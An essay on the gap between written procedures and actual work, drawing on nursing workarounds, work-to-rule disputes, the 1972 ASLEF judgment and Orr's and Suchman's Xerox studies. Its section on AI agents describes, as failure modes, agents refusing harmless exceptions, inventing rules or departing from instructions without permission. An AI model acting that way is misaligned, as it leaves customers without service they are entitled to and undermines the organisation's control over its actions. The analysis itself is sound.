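# Written procedure, actual work, and AI agents that follow instructions literally

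## What the written procedure says and what workers do

Most organisations write down how their work should be done. A procedure, also called a standard operating procedure or SOP, is an ordered set of steps for one task, such as giving a patient a medicine or restarting a boiler. Workers often do the task differently. Researchers in industrial safety and ergonomics (the study of people at work and the tools and conditions they work with) use the term "work-as-imagined" for the work as managers and designers suppose it to be and as procedures describe it, and "work-as-done" for what people actually do to get it finished.

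Giving medicines on a hospital ward is an ordinary example. Many hospitals use an electronic system for this, and nurses wheel a computer on a trolley to the bedside to see the order and record the dose. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Erik Hollnagel, PhD* (2019), the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel describes Australian research on nurses who worked this way. The nurses were supposed to bring the trolley everywhere, but they could not take it into the room of a patient in sterile conditions, so they found ways around the requirement. Hollnagel adds that the regulations sometimes contradict each other.

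Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025), in *I know I shouldn't but …*, studied the same job in six wards of two Australian hospitals. They first mapped the prescribed steps at each hospital, using medication policies, training sessions and advice from staff who had introduced the system. Observers then spent 91 shifts or parts of shifts on the wards, shadowing individual nurses on 61 of them and using the map to spot departures. The researchers define a workaround as a practice that departs from the prescribed procedure to get past a real or perceived barrier to a goal, or to reach the goal more easily. They saw workarounds routinely. Most of the nurses felt torn, because they thought workarounds were necessary for good care but were reluctant to break policy. They described the same habits both as the mark of an expert nurse and as unsafe. The study examined how nurses experience workarounds,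 so it is good evidence that workarounds are common and uncomfortable, but much weaker evidence about whether they help or harm patients.

### From French ergonomics to resilience engineering

The distinction is older than its English names. In an extract on On Work's *Theme* page for ergonomics, the ergonomist François Daniellou recounts that two French teams began to analyse work in detail just before and after the Second World War, though neither set out to do ergonomics. One team belonged to a psychological testing laboratory at the national railway company. Pacaud, a researcher there, was studying how to rate and validate the tests, which led her to leave the laboratory and watch the work itself, presumably because nobody can tell whether a test picks good railway workers without knowing what the workers do.

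Steven Shorrock, editor of the air-safety magazine *HindSight*, traces the contrast between work as prescribed (*le travail prescrit*) and work as carried out (*le travail réalisé*) to André Ombredane and Jean-Marie Faverge's 1955 book *L'analyse du travail* ("The analysis of work"). In his account, which appears in Hodges' Model's *Fallacies of Work as Imagined* (2019), early ergonomists realised that they had to study both.

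Later writers in this tradition distinguish the task from the activity. The task consists of objectives, constraints and the means that the job requires. *Analysis of Activities, Tasks and Work Systems* (2011), in the International Labour Organization (ILO) Encyclopaedia, defines the activity as the behaviours and resources that a worker uses so that work occurs. Two of its examples show how the two can differ. Sperandio (1972) found that air traffic controllers switched strategies as traffic increased, apparently to keep their own load bearable while still meeting the requirements of the task. De Keyser and Housiaux (1989) compared engineers with operators starting up a power plant. The operators sometimes misunderstood how the process variables were connected, but they performed almost as well as the engineers because they took more variables into account and checked them more often. A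 description of the task alone would not have included those extra checks.

These ergonomists opposed a view that came from the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor, who developed scientific management around the turn of the twentieth century and published a book on it in 1911. *What does Work-As-Imagined (WAI) And Work-As-Done (WAD) Mean?* (Hollnagel, 2014) sets out its principles as a sequence. Managers analyse each task to find the most efficient way to do it, select people whose abilities match, train them to perform as specified, and use pay to ensure they comply. The assumption is that the plan is correct from the start, and that a worker who departs from it is working less effectively. *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?* (Hollnagel, 2017) finds the same assumption in modern quality management and in "lean" production, a later family of methods for cutting waste.

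Workers disliked Taylor's system partly because planners set their tasks without consulting them, often with a fixed time for each. But prescribed times can also help staff. The ILO Encyclopaedia describes a Canadian method that assigns an average time to each nursing task, so that a hospital can calculate every morning how much care its patients need. In a number of hospitals, the calculation showed a shortage of nurses that could not have been measured without prescribed times.

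The English terms spread with resilience engineering, a school of safety research in which Hollnagel is a leading figure. Its adherents believe that success and failure arise in basically the same way, from people doing what seems right at the time with the information, time and resources they have. So they study successful everyday work as well as accidents, to learn how people adjust and how an organisation could make this easier.

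Hollnagel defines work-as-imagined broadly, as all the assumptions, explicit or implicit, that people have about how work should be done. This includes a nurse's plan for her own morning, but if that plan is wrong, she finds out within the hour and changes it. Someone writing a procedure has to imagine other people's work, at another time and place, often from late and partly obsolete information, and has little chance to notice a mismatch. Experience of the job doesn't always prevent this. Thompson, Shapiro and Ponton (2023) observe in *The importance of understanding work-as-done* that a manager may picture the work as it was when he or she used to do it.

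### What people report about their work

Shorrock divides the subject more finely, separating work-as-prescribed (rules, procedures, checklists and job descriptions) from how managers imagine the work, since the two can differ. Prescriptions can also conflict with each other. In *'Medical clearance' and referral to liaison psychiatry*, Gillett, Westwood and colleagues (2024) examined how general hospitals in England refer patients to psychiatrists. National guidance favours providing psychiatric care alongside medical care, but many services wanted "medical clearance" first, a term that local policies rarely defined. Of the junior doctors who answered a survey, 55% reported that such terms had delayed a patient's care. Some deliberately worked around the criteria, and one explained that "it's technically impossible to meet the criteria, so we just wing it".

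Shorrock's other addition is work-as-disclosed, which is what people say or write about work. *Three spaces for work-as-disclosed* summarizes the reasons Shorrock (2020) gives for its differences from work-as-done: lack of knowledge about the work, difficulty in putting technical matters into words, and fear of the consequences of disclosure. Fear matters most for anyone checking a procedure. An employee who expects blame for a departure has good reason to describe the official version, so a manager who asks staff how they do a job may hear only what is in the manual. Patient Safety Learning's *Reflection on the varieties of human work*, by a patient safety manager in the English health service, makes this point about inspections, where staff tailor what they say to the audience.

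Some of the nurses whom Debono and colleagues interviewed denied using or tolerating workarounds, which the observers saw routinely. Human Reliability's article *Human factors safety critical task analysis (SCTA)* describes industrial staff who claim in a workshop that they operate a certain valve frequently, then struggle to find it on site. This is an anecdote from a consultancy that sells the method, but it shows why analysts walk through a task as well as asking about it.

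People behave differently in front of an observer, so a study like that of Debono and colleagues may well undercount departures from the procedure. Much work also happens in the head, where an observer can't see it. In *Who Are We to Judge?*, Shorrock (2023) argues that nobody can record work completely, and that people who judge it afterwards rely on substitutes such as incident reports, interviews, video and data logs. They compare these with the procedure, which is also a substitute for the work itself.

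### Why a written text cannot cover all of the work

Better procedures often narrow the gap. The same consultancy reports decades-old procedures that had not been updated after changes to the plant, while operators relied on their own notes; revising those procedures would clearly help. Hollnagel, though, holds that nobody can prescribe work precisely, "in practice as well as in principle". He argues that every procedure is written for a situation in which certain equipment is in place and certain things have already been done, and that it fits only as long as actual conditions stay close to that situation. Chip makers and drug manufacturers can keep conditions close to those assumed because they spend a great deal to control their surroundings, but most industries cannot.

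Suppose the right way to give a medicine depends on ten conditions, each either present or absent, such as the patient being asleep, the patient being in isolation, or the network being down. Ten conditions make 1,024 combinations, and an eleventh doubles the number. Most combinations never arise or make no difference, but the procedure's writer has to think of the conditions in the first place and guess in advance which combinations will matter. A longer procedure covers more cases but takes longer to search at the bedside. The Swedish study *Exploring how patient involvement is enacted in the Swedish national system*, which looked at the groups that produce national clinical pathways, argues that overly detailed steering documents are rarely helpful and that people need room to adapt.

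Workers also run short of time and tools. Shorrock, quoted by Patient Safety Learning, writes that the conditions procedures assume are "often somewhat more optimal than those found in practice", and he names staffing, competence, equipment and time among those conditions. A nurse with too many patients can be unable to complete every step for each of them, even when nothing unexpected happens.

Workers also have to balance competing goals. Hollnagel calls one such conflict the efficiency–thoroughness trade-off, because people at work usually feel they must give up some thoroughness to be efficient. Procedures rarely specify how much to give up, and the organisation tends to decide afterwards. Shorrock paraphrases Hollnagel as saying that managers want speed as long as all goes well, but after an accident they blame the worker for not having taken more care. Even a complete set of correct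 rules would leave workers to decide which goal to put first when they are busy. This is partly why following rules exactly, a tactic trade unions call work-to-rule, can slow an organisation down.

Workers are not always right to depart from the manual. The Australian nurses who could not wheel a computer into a sterile room had a sound reason to depart from the requirement. But Debono and colleagues also mention research on barcode systems in which nurses scanned a barcode on a sticker or a piece of paper instead of the patient's wristband. The wristband scan is meant to confirm that the patient should get the medicine, and scanning a sticker kept elsewhere cannot confirm that. Both practices are workarounds, so the term does not distinguish good departures from bad ones.

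Other cases are harder to judge. *Guideline developers are not the only experts*, a commentary on the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, points out that experienced family doctors sometimes send patients home without taking a full set of vital signs. If a guideline made the full set compulsory, some patients who would previously have gone home safely would have an abnormal reading and need further investigation. The argument is reasonable if the doctors' judgement is as good as the commentary supposes. But skipping measurements to avoid needless referrals also means losing readings that could show when a doctor is wrong.

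Hollnagel recommends finding out what shapes the work and keeping its variation within acceptable limits. He thinks it is misleading to ask whether the plan or the work is right. He would neither force the work to match the plan nor rewrite the plan to match whatever people happen to do, since working conditions keep changing and the work changes with them. His advice is sensible, but it leaves open who sets the limits and how a worker can tell in the moment where they are.

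### AI agents and written policies

The same problem now arises with AI agents. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing, including how to answer a question or follow an instruction. On its own it produces only text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to other systems, such as an airline's bookings or a company's email, and let it use them to work through a task of many steps with little or no human help between steps.

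An organisation that deploys an agent usually gives it a policy, the written rules that the agent must obey. In the simplest arrangement, the policy is ordinary prose, like a staff handbook, and the developers put it in the agent's instructions, before any customer messages. Alongside it, they list the available tools, with a short description of what each one does and what information it needs.

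A tool call is one action that the agent takes in a software system. Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to move a flight to the next day. The model produces a short structured request containing the name of a lookup tool and the customer's booking number. Conventional software runs the lookup and adds the result, including the ticket type, to the model's input. Depending on the policy's rule for that ticket type, the model either issues a second call to change the booking or tells the customer that no change is possible. The loop continues until the request is dealt with. The second call changes a real record, and no person reviews it first unless the developers have built in a check.

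An agent in this position resembles a new nurse on her first shift who has been given the medication policy. The agent's policy is work-as-prescribed, written earlier and elsewhere by people imagining future cases. But the nurse can also see that the room is sterile, and by the end of the week her colleagues will have shown her what the ward does about the trolley. The agent has the policy, the customer's messages, the results of its tool calls and what it learned in training about this kind of work. If the airline's staff have a usual way of handling a case that the policy does not fit, the agent will not learn of it unless someone has written it down and supplied it.

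An agent given the manual therefore has a description of work-as-imagined. Where the manual differs from the actual work, the agent may apply the words of a rule in a case where the author plainly meant something more or something different, a failure this report calls literalism. Or it may depart from its instructions, or from their evident purpose, without permission, which the report calls unsanctioned improvisation. A single agent could do both, refusing a harmless exception for one customer and inventing a rule for the next.

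## What happens when workers follow every rule

Staff depart from procedure every day, but it is hard to tell how much their departures contribute. A work-to-rule can give some indication. In this form of industrial action, employees with a grievance come to work as usual but do only what the written rules require. The equipment, staff and rules are the same as the week before, so if the service slows down, it presumably depended on things people did outside the rules or against them. This is only a rough test, because unions often ban overtime at the same time and choose which rules to emphasise.

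### Four disputes

British postal workers worked to rule in January 1962, after the government rejected a pay claim. Striking was risky for them. According to *The Post Office work to rule*, an article in a socialist paper written during the dispute, the Attorney-General had declared in 1946 that civil servants who struck would lose their jobs and pensions. Time magazine reported that drivers, who normally double- or triple-parked their mail trucks at the railway terminals, now waited for a space at the kerb and missed the trains. Postmen made sure to carry no more than the regulation load of 35 lb (16 kg).

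On the second day, many parts of Britain had no letter or parcel deliveries, and telegrams ran up to eight hours late, The Press reported in *Mails Delayed* (1962). The Post Office at first blamed snow and frost, but the service remained poor after the weather improved. On 10 January it announced that it was suspending the parcel service in and out of London. By 23 January the Postmaster-General, Reginald Bevins, put the extra spending at about £250,000 and the lost postal revenue at about £750,000, according to Hansard (1962), the official record of Parliament. A week later he said that 75% of letters were arriving the day after collection. In the same exchange, an MP complained that only three of 123 letters to one newspaper had arrived on time on 20 January (Hansard, 1962).

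The British railway dispute of April 1972 followed a similar course. Three unions banned overtime, rest-day and Sunday working and told their members to work to rule. One rule required a driver to satisfy himself that his engine was in order. Drivers normally did this without delaying the train, but a driver who wanted to could spend a very long time on it. The action began at midnight, and later the same day the employment secretary, Maurice Macmillan, described serious dislocation (Hansard, 1972). One MP asked why "total chaos" should follow when people work to rule, and whether the rule book should be changed. On 25 April, after the unions had called off the action, Macmillan reported that services were virtually normal (Hansard, 1972). The quick recovery suggests that the disruption came from the way people had been working rather than from the track or the trains, but it does not show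 how much was due to the rule book and how much to the overtime ban.

In air traffic control, the rule at issue was the minimum distance between aircraft. Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2008), which reprints the chronology of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives the controllers' side. In July 1968 Michael Rock, president of a new controllers' organisation called PATCO, said that FAA supervisors were breaching this minimum to fit in more traffic. He announced that PATCO's members would from then on "go by the procedures in the manual". On 19 July, 1,927 aircraft near New York took off or landed late, some by up to three hours. *FAA History Lesson* (2007) gives the FAA's account that the controllers' slowdown worsened congestion whose root cause was an inadequate and long-neglected system in a busy tourist season.

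If Rock was right, the shortcut had kept flights on time by using up a safety margin, so the delays did not justify going back to it. Time reported that the FAA responded to that summer's congestion by proposing to limit hourly flights at the busiest airports. The limit would reduce traffic to what the airports could handle and leave the separation standards unchanged.

French customs officers began a work-to-rule on 4 March 2019, weeks before Britain was due to leave the European Union. They wanted more staff and better pay. The Connexion's *French customs staff impose Brexit work to rule* reported that they were following safety and customs law to the letter. In practice, they questioned passengers for longer and checked bags more thoroughly. Euronews (2019) reported delays of up to two hours for Eurostar trains in Paris. Later that month, according to Which?, queues for passengers leaving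 Paris reached six hours, and Eurostar told passengers booked to Paris not to travel until at least 3 April. But a union official quoted in Bloomberg's *Brexit Foretaste on Display as French Customs Staff Work to Rule* (2019) called the action a demonstration of the deeper checks to come after Brexit. The officers may therefore have been demonstrating future rules as well as applying existing ones, which makes this case a weaker test than the other three.

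### Why a small delay builds up

A made-up example shows how one rule can have such large effects. A clerk at a parcel counter clears 180 parcels an hour, or one every 20 seconds, by weighing only those that look heavy. People bring in 150 an hour, so the clerk keeps up. But the rule is to weigh every parcel, and obeying it doubles the time per parcel to 40 seconds, which halves output to 90 an hour. A backlog grows by 60 parcels an hour and reaches 480 by the end of an eight-hour shift. When the clerk goes back to the usual method, the counter can clear only 30 more parcels an hour than arrive, so the backlog takes 16 working hours to clear.

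At a quiet counter with 60 parcels an hour, the same clerk could weigh every parcel and nobody would notice. The damage therefore depends on both the rule and how close the service already is to its limit. This fits the FAA's account of New York, where summer traffic had left little spare capacity.

In 1962 the Postmaster-General said that only a fifth of postmen were working to rule, which their union denied. If five counters like the one above shared 750 parcels an hour, one clerk in the five who weighed everything would cut their joint capacity from 900 to 810, and no backlog would form. A second such clerk would cut it to 720, and a backlog would form. So if the Postmaster-General's figure was correct, the London parcel service must have had very little slack, or the action must have been concentrated at points where one delay holds up everyone else's work, as when a truck misses its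 train.

### Safety, goodwill and obstruction

The term "work-to-rule" covers at least three different practices. One is obeying a rule in full, which was PATCO's stated aim with a safety rule. Another is refusing overtime or unpaid duties, which withdraws extra effort but need not change how workers apply any rule. A third is reading a rule in a deliberately obstructive way, as when a driver spends far longer checking an engine than necessary. This is a form of malicious compliance, which means obeying an instruction to the letter while knowing that doing so will defeat its purpose.

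Workers who fully obey a safety rule test whether their organisation can run within its own rules. If they interpret the rules to obstruct work, they test how much trouble a hostile reader can make within the wording. Withdrawing effort tests neither, though it may show that the employer has too few staff or relies on favours. Most real disputes mix these behaviours, and the 1972 railway action involved all three to some degree.

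When Ontario teachers worked to rule in 2015, they withdrew effort rather than reading rules too literally. ETFO Voice's *Working-To-Rule to Protect Our Union, Our Values and Our Profession*, a union account of the campaign, explains that teachers stopped writing report card comments, attending ministry meetings and taking part in the province's Grade 3 and Grade 6 tests. Four days later, the testing agency postponed the tests indefinitely.

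Earlier Ontario campaigns left the tests in place, so researchers can compare results. Johnson (2011), in *Do Strikes and Work-to-Rule Campaigns Change Elementary School Assessment Results*, used the Grade 3 and Grade 6 tests from 1998/99 to 2003/04, when over 10% of schools experienced a work-to-rule and about 5% a strike. Work-to-rule campaigns were associated with substantially lower results. In Grade 3 the results of disadvantaged schools fell most, whereas in Grade 6 those of advantaged schools did. This reversal between grades has no obvious explanation. The nearest figures for the size of the effect in these schools are for strikes. Johnson (2020), in *Disadvantaged students suffer from school strikes*, estimated that a 10-day strike lowered the Grade 6 mathematics pass rate by 2.61 percentage points at a school where 12% of parents had some university education, and by 4.1 points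 where only 7% did. The effect of a work-to-rule could well be smaller, because classrooms stay open.

This kind of association can mislead because schools with disputes may differ from other schools in ways the data do not capture. To address this problem for strikes, Baker (2011), in *Industrial Actions in Schools*, followed the same groups of pupils from Grade 3 to Grade 6, which cancelled out fixed differences between schools. Strikes in Grades 5 and 6 cut the growth in mathematics scores by 29% of the standard deviation across school cohorts, whereas a simple comparison of schools with and without strikes showed almost no effect. Baker did not examine work-to-rule, but the difference between these results is a reason to treat Johnson's estimates as provisional. They could as easily be too low as too high.

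The most closely argued measurement comes from a lawsuit over aircraft maintenance. In 2019 American Airlines accused its mechanics of taking too long over repairs and refusing overtime and maintenance trips while their unions negotiated new contracts. By the airline's count, reported in Fortune (2019), the average number of aircraft out of service at 7 a.m. rose from 36 in early February to 44 in mid-May. The unions blamed other causes, including the season and more fault reports from pilots. An expert for the airline controlled for these, the weather and the age of the aircraft in a statistical analysis, and still found significant increases in delays and cancellations. The court accepted this as proof of a concerted slowdown, according to Midpage's *American Airlines Inc v. Transport Workers Union of America, AFL-CIO* (2019). But the airline complained that mechanics worked slowly, not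 that they followed the maintenance manual too closely, so the figures measure the effect of reduced effort and are weak evidence about the effect of following the manual.

### How obeying the rulebook can break a contract

The British government took the 1972 railway dispute to court. A central question under the Industrial Relations Act 1971 was whether the railwaymen were breaking their contracts of employment. The unions' barrister argued that withdrawing goodwill was different from failing to perform a contract. The Court of Appeal ruled against the unions on 19 May in *Secretary of State for Employment v. Associated Society of Locomotive Engineers* (Denning, Buckley and Roskill, 1972). It held that the men were free to refuse Sunday and rest-day work, and even to be obstructive, but that the work-to-rule was a breach of contract. The three judges gave different reasons, which can be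 read in the extracts in *Secretary of State for Employment v ASLEF (No 2)*.

Lord Denning had two arguments. The first was that rules must fit together sensibly and people must read them in line with "the way they have been applied in practice", so a driver who acts on an unreasonable reading breaks the contract. The second was that a man who sets out with others to produce chaos cannot defend himself by saying "I am only obeying the rule book", although the same conduct in good faith would be acceptable.

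Lord Justice Buckley held that, because the railway was a commercial undertaking, each contract contained an implied term against frustrating its commercial object, even by conduct that kept to the literal wording. He added that an employer could not use this term to demand excess hours or an unsafe system of work.

Lord Justice Roskill was more cautious. He accepted that in theory goodwill has nothing to do with performance, since a person can perform a contract grudgingly, or fail to perform it despite honest efforts. But he doubted that the two were so separate in practice, because work done without goodwill could "all too easily" become a breach of some express or implied term.

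Denning's argument from motive is the least satisfactory of these because it makes the same conduct lawful or unlawful depending on what the worker hoped to achieve. The argument from interpretation avoids this problem. It also agrees with Brightmine's summary, *Secretary of State for Employment v ASLEF (No 2)* (1972), which treats works rules as guides to how people should do the work, not as contract terms in themselves.

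Later courts have not settled how far the duty extends. In 2002 the Privy Council, hearing an appeal from Bermuda about an overtime ban in the port of Hamilton, held that workers who perform their duties obstructively might be taking industrial action, but workers who refuse tasks outside the contract are not. Thompsons' *Burgess and others v Stevedoring Services Limited [2002] IRLR 810* welcomed the decision from the unions' side but called its analysis too simple, and expected British courts to limit it to the facts of the case.

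The 1972 judgments imply that an employee owes the employer a sensible reading of the rules, but no rulebook can fully spell out what a sensible reading is. The railways had tried, with a rule to make every effort to keep trains moving and prevent avoidable delay, and the men working to rule ignored it. Even a driver who wanted to obey that rule had to know from doing the job how many minutes to spend on an engine, because the rule didn't specify it.

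A Texas court faced the same difficulty in the American Airlines case. Its *Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2019) required the unions to take all reasonable steps to stop mechanics from failing to complete repairs "as they would in the normal course". The court rejected the unions' objections that the order was vague and set an unlawful productivity target. Because the order defined proper work by usual practice, anyone applying it needed to know what the mechanics usually did.

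Employers can also repeal troublesome rules, as the MP suggested in 1972. According to Hansard (1962), when telephone engineers worked to rule that year, Bevins suspended or partly suspended a few provisions in six areas, and the change affected just over 100 of 70,000 men. He also promised to review the postal rules, but said they should not cause delay "if interpreted with good will and common sense" (Hansard, 1962). So he mostly wanted to keep the rules and have staff keep using their discretion.

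### Withheld knowledge and missing knowledge

An AI agent that has only a written policy to guide it is in some ways like a worker on a work-to-rule. If postmen and train drivers cannot keep a service going by the rules alone, the rules leave out necessary information, and an agent that has only the rules lacks it. But the workers know the usual practice and choose not to follow it, which is why the railways could return to normal as soon as the action stopped. An agent may never have learned the usual practice, in which case it cannot return to it.

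The losses of 1962 probably overstate the harm ordinary literalism would do, because strikers pick the readings that cause the most delay and an agent would not normally have that aim. But strikers also know what they are holding back, so they can relax a rule when somebody might get hurt. An agent that lacks this knowledge cannot reliably make that exception. Its errors also come unannounced, unlike a union's action, so a company may not notice them until customers complain.

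Denning's point about interpretation in the railway case would apply to an agent that misreads a policy, because an agent cannot read rules in the light of practice if nobody has given it access to that practice. His point about motive would not apply if the agent had no intention to disrupt. Roskill's remark that honest efforts can still fall short fits such an agent best. Buckley's appeal to purpose is riskier, because an agent that puts the purpose above the wording may break rules it should have kept, a dilemma human workers also face.

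An agent that follows instructions literally may still know how the work is usually done. A language model learns a good deal about ordinary work in training, and at the parcel counter it might well be able to work out that nobody needs to weigh an obviously light packet. It might still weigh every one because its instructions are to obey the policy. Developers could check this by asking the model, separately from the task, how an experienced clerk would handle the case. If it answers well but still acts literally, that would suggest it needs clearer permission to use what it knows. If it answers poorly, more discretion would only lead it to guess, and the developers would first have to explain how clerks do the work.

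## Copier technicians and the repair manual

In the 1980s Julian Orr, an anthropologist at Xerox, studied how the company's technicians repaired photocopiers. Xerox's manuals prescribed how to do the repairs, but the technicians often worked differently and took some care to hide it. *Talking about Machines* (Orr, 1996) describes the job as a continuous, highly skilled improvisation involving the technician, the customer and the machine.

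Orr knew the trade better than most outside observers would. According to Stewart Brand's *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine*, Orr had learned technical skills in the military and joined Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1979 to support two machines under development. By 1984 he was studying the technicians. He took three weeks of company training on the 1075, a copier introduced in 1982, then watched technicians work in customers' offices.

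Each technician looked after particular machines and usually worked alone, but teammates ate together whenever they could and talked about faults. Xerox had designed the 1075 for fewer than 40,000 copies a month, but some customers made six or seven times as many, so it soon developed faults that nobody had anticipated.

### Steps without reasons

The manual contained "fault isolation procedures", which were decision trees. A technician looked up the symptom or error code, carried out the first test and followed the branch that matched the result. The branch ended in a repair or sent the technician to another tree. Brand reproduces the tree for copies with too dark a background. Most of its tests lead to further trees on other pages, and none comes with an explanation of its purpose.

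Orr found that technicians tried to work out the purpose of each test anyway, because they wanted to know what they were doing. They did not object to documents as such, and they valued the schematic diagrams, which helped them trace a fault to its cause by showing how the machine's electrical and mechanical systems were connected.

Managers wanted the trees partly because the supply of technicians trained by the US military dried up after the Vietnam War ended in 1975, and Xerox decided to use less skilled people, who would need exact directions. *The User-Developer Convergence*, a thesis on software development that discusses Orr's work, adds that managers hoped to depend less on individuals who might leave. They also equated good service with uniform service, and uniform service with following the manual. Orr also saw a less benign motive, since a company that controls the knowledge needed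 for a job can hire cheaper staff.

Xerox soon gave up on hiring less skilled technicians but kept the trees. As late as 1992, the company's official position was that a technician only needed to know how to read and how to use hand tools (Orr and Crowfoot, *Design by Anecdote*, 1992).

### A misleading error code

Orr recorded a senior technician telling colleagues about a fault in a 1075. The machine had four parts called dicorotrons, which controlled the electric fields that formed the copy. On older machines, a short circuit in a dicorotron could burn out the XER circuit board. Xerox introduced a new board that survived the short, but this changed the symptoms. The short now tripped a protective cut-out in the power supply and crashed the machine, which displayed error code E053 when it came back on.

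Many faults could produce E053. The manual's entry for it listed components to replace but did not mention dicorotrons, so a technician who followed it could spend hours installing new parts while the copier kept crashing.

The storyteller and a colleague named Weber spent four hours on the machine. Eventually they ran it long enough for a second code, F066, to appear alongside E053. F066 pointed to the parts that form the image, so they now suspected that one of those parts had shorted and was causing the crashes. They checked the dicorotrons, found a dead one and replaced it, and the copier ran normally.

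The manual's entry for F066 correctly led straight to the dicorotrons. But F066 appeared only some of the time, and the E053 entry gave technicians no reason to wait for it. Colleagues who heard the story learned that on a machine with the new board, E053 could mean a shorted dicorotron even without F066. They also learned why, so they could recognise the fault in a slightly different form.

The technicians called such accounts war stories. Orr and Crowfoot explain that a war story combines facts about the machine with the circumstances in which somebody found them to be true. The circumstances make the facts more credible and also limit where they apply. This story applies only to machines with the new board, because an older machine with the same short would have behaved differently. A listener judges whether the situation in the story is close enough to that of the copier at hand.

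Technicians also exchanged stories in the middle of a difficult repair, when they had many facts they could not reconcile. Orr observed that they solved most hard cases by reinterpreting facts they already had and testing the new interpretation. A second technician helped by bringing another point of view and knowledge of other past cases. Technicians cannot use a decision tree this way, because it gives the next test without the reasoning they would need to debate it.

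### Canonical and noncanonical practice

In *Organizational Learning and Communities-of-Practice*, Brown and Duguid (1991), two of Orr's associates, turned his findings into a general argument about organisations. They distinguish canonical practice, which is work as described in manuals, training programmes and job descriptions, from noncanonical practice, which is the unofficial ways people actually do it. The distinction is close to the one between work-as-imagined and work-as-done, but Brown and Duguid put more weight on learning. They argue that workers who share a job form an informal "community of practice", in which they teach newcomers and solve new problems.

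They attribute the gap partly to hindsight. A finished repair looks like a short series of steps from symptom to cause, and someone who sees only the finished repair will write down those steps. During the repair, the technician does not yet know which symptoms matter, and conditions may change as the work goes on. A later write-up of the dicorotron repair would take three lines and leave out most of what happened in the four hours.

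Brown and Duguid's main warning is that managers who rely on the official description of work when they try to improve it may remove something the work depends on. Xerox came close to doing this. When Orr's findings circulated, some managers concluded that technicians were wasting paid time in conversation and suggested cutting back on it to save money. The conversation had no function according to the manual, but Orr reported that it was how technicians learned to fix faults the manual did not cover.

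Orr and Crowfoot describe a radio project in Colorado that began when a district manager was impressed by a furnace repairman who talked to his colleagues by radio all day. The manager arranged for copier technicians to try the same thing. The planners agreed that technicians should keep any time they saved, but worried that the company would give them more work instead. The technicians found that the radios helped with diagnosis, spare parts and training. Brand reports that headquarters then decided it could employ fewer technicians because they were more efficient, and reduced the radios' power and range to save money, which made it harder for technicians in the district to reach each other.

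Some technicians hid how they worked. One told a PARC researcher that he never wrote notes in his manual, because an inspector might take them as a sign of nonstandard service. He kept his tips on a separate cheat sheet. Duguid (2012), in *On rereading. Suchman and Situated Action*, points out that a technician who appears to follow the instructions conceals both how inadequate they are and what he or she has learned by departing from them. Managers then see repaired copiers and apparent compliance, and reasonably conclude that the manual works.

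### A plan as a resource for action

Lucy Suchman, another anthropologist at PARC, opposed the view, then common in artificial intelligence research, that people act by forming a plan and carrying it out. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), she argued that people use a plan or a set of instructions as a resource while they act, along with whatever they can see, hear and try out, and that it does not determine what they do. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker later applied her argument to safety procedures.

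Suchman illustrates the difference with a shopping list, an example she takes from the philosopher John Searle. The list specifies what the shopper should bring home, but not which aisles to walk down or how to choose between two brands of butter. The shopper uses it to decide what to look for and to check that nothing is missing, and works out the rest in the shop. Suchman holds that instructions are always incomplete in this way, because a reader has to connect the words with actual objects and movements, and any further explanation adds more words that the reader has to connect. Xerox had run into this problem with its customers. Duguid repeats a story that someone there proposed a second set of instructions to explain the first.

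Her case study was a large photocopier with a computerised help system. A user answered on-screen questions about the originals and the copies wanted. The program matched the answers to a plan for the job and displayed the plan's instructions a few at a time. When sensors detected certain actions, such as closing a cover, the next display appeared. The program also checked the job backwards from its last step to find what remained to be done, so it could skip instructions the user had already carried out.

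The designers assumed that a detected action meant the user had understood the screen and followed it. But many of the actions described on a screen had no sensor to detect them. If a user misread the instruction for one of those, the next screen could still appear, and the user would take it as confirmation that everything so far was correct.

Suchman videotaped people using the system for the first time, some of them in pairs so that they would explain their thinking to each other. She then set out side by side what the users said and did, which of their actions the machine could detect, what it displayed, and why the designers had it display that. She could usually tell from the conversation what the users were trying to do, but the machine could detect only button presses and cover movements. Even very intelligent users could fail to follow the instructions. Brand recounts that in one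 of Suchman's recordings, the computational linguist Ronald Kaplan and Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, struggled with a copier for over an hour and a half and failed to copy an article.

A modern language model could understand much of what those users said, which the 1985 program could not do at all, but it would still be limited to the input it received. If an AI agent can detect that a customer pressed a button but not that the paper is loaded upside down, it may make the same false assumption as the help system.

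Herbert Simon and Alonso Vera also criticized Suchman's argument from within artificial intelligence. They took her to mean that people improvise instead of planning, and replied that people plainly do use plans. Duguid considers this a misreading, because she wanted to explain how people use plans, not to deny that they do. He is right about her main claim, but some of her wording is easy to misread. She describes smoothly running activity as "neither rule-based nor procedural", which is hard to accept of a technician working through a printed list of tests. Her more modest claim about how people use plans is enough to explain what happened at Xerox, where technicians did consult the manual and had to decide what its entries meant for a particular machine.

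The argument also applied to office work. Fikes and Henderson (1980), in *On Supporting the Use of Procedures in Office Work*, had already argued that carrying out an office procedure differs in kind from a computer executing one, because office staff often have to work out what to do from the goal of the task. Suchman (1983) used a case from an accounting office to argue that system designers knew how important procedures were but ignored the work of carrying them out.

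### How far the evidence goes

Orr, Suchman, Brown, Fikes and Henderson all worked at PARC, and Duguid acknowledges a connection with it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate research groups would be. Orr's fieldwork covered one occupation in one company, and his preliminary study for the radio project covered four teams in three weeks. His technical background helped him follow the jargon, but it may also have made him more inclined to side with the technicians against their managers.

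War stories are also a biased sample of repairs. Technicians did not tell them about routine jobs, and a good story raised the teller's reputation. The stories show that the manual could fail badly, but not how often it did. PARC researchers wrote that Xerox would have lost its customers if technicians had followed the manual to its last resort, replacing the machine. The researchers offer this only as their opinion, though a work-to-rule would have tested it.

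Workers can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Suchman cites a study by Amerine and Bilmes (1979) of a third-grade science class in which children took turns doing an experiment with two equivalent pans of water. After one child failed with the first pan and another succeeded with the second, the class decided that the second pan was lucky, and soon nobody would use the first. A technician who replaces a part just before a fault happens to clear could start a similar belief and spread it to other technicians by telling the story well.

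The closest thing to a measurement came from a PARC project called Eureka, a database of technicians' own repair tips. It grew out of an expert system for diagnosing faults, which technicians had dismissed in 1991 because it covered only common faults they could already fix. A technician submitted a tip, a local expert helped refine it, and other technicians and engineers checked it before release, which would have caught at least some lucky pans.

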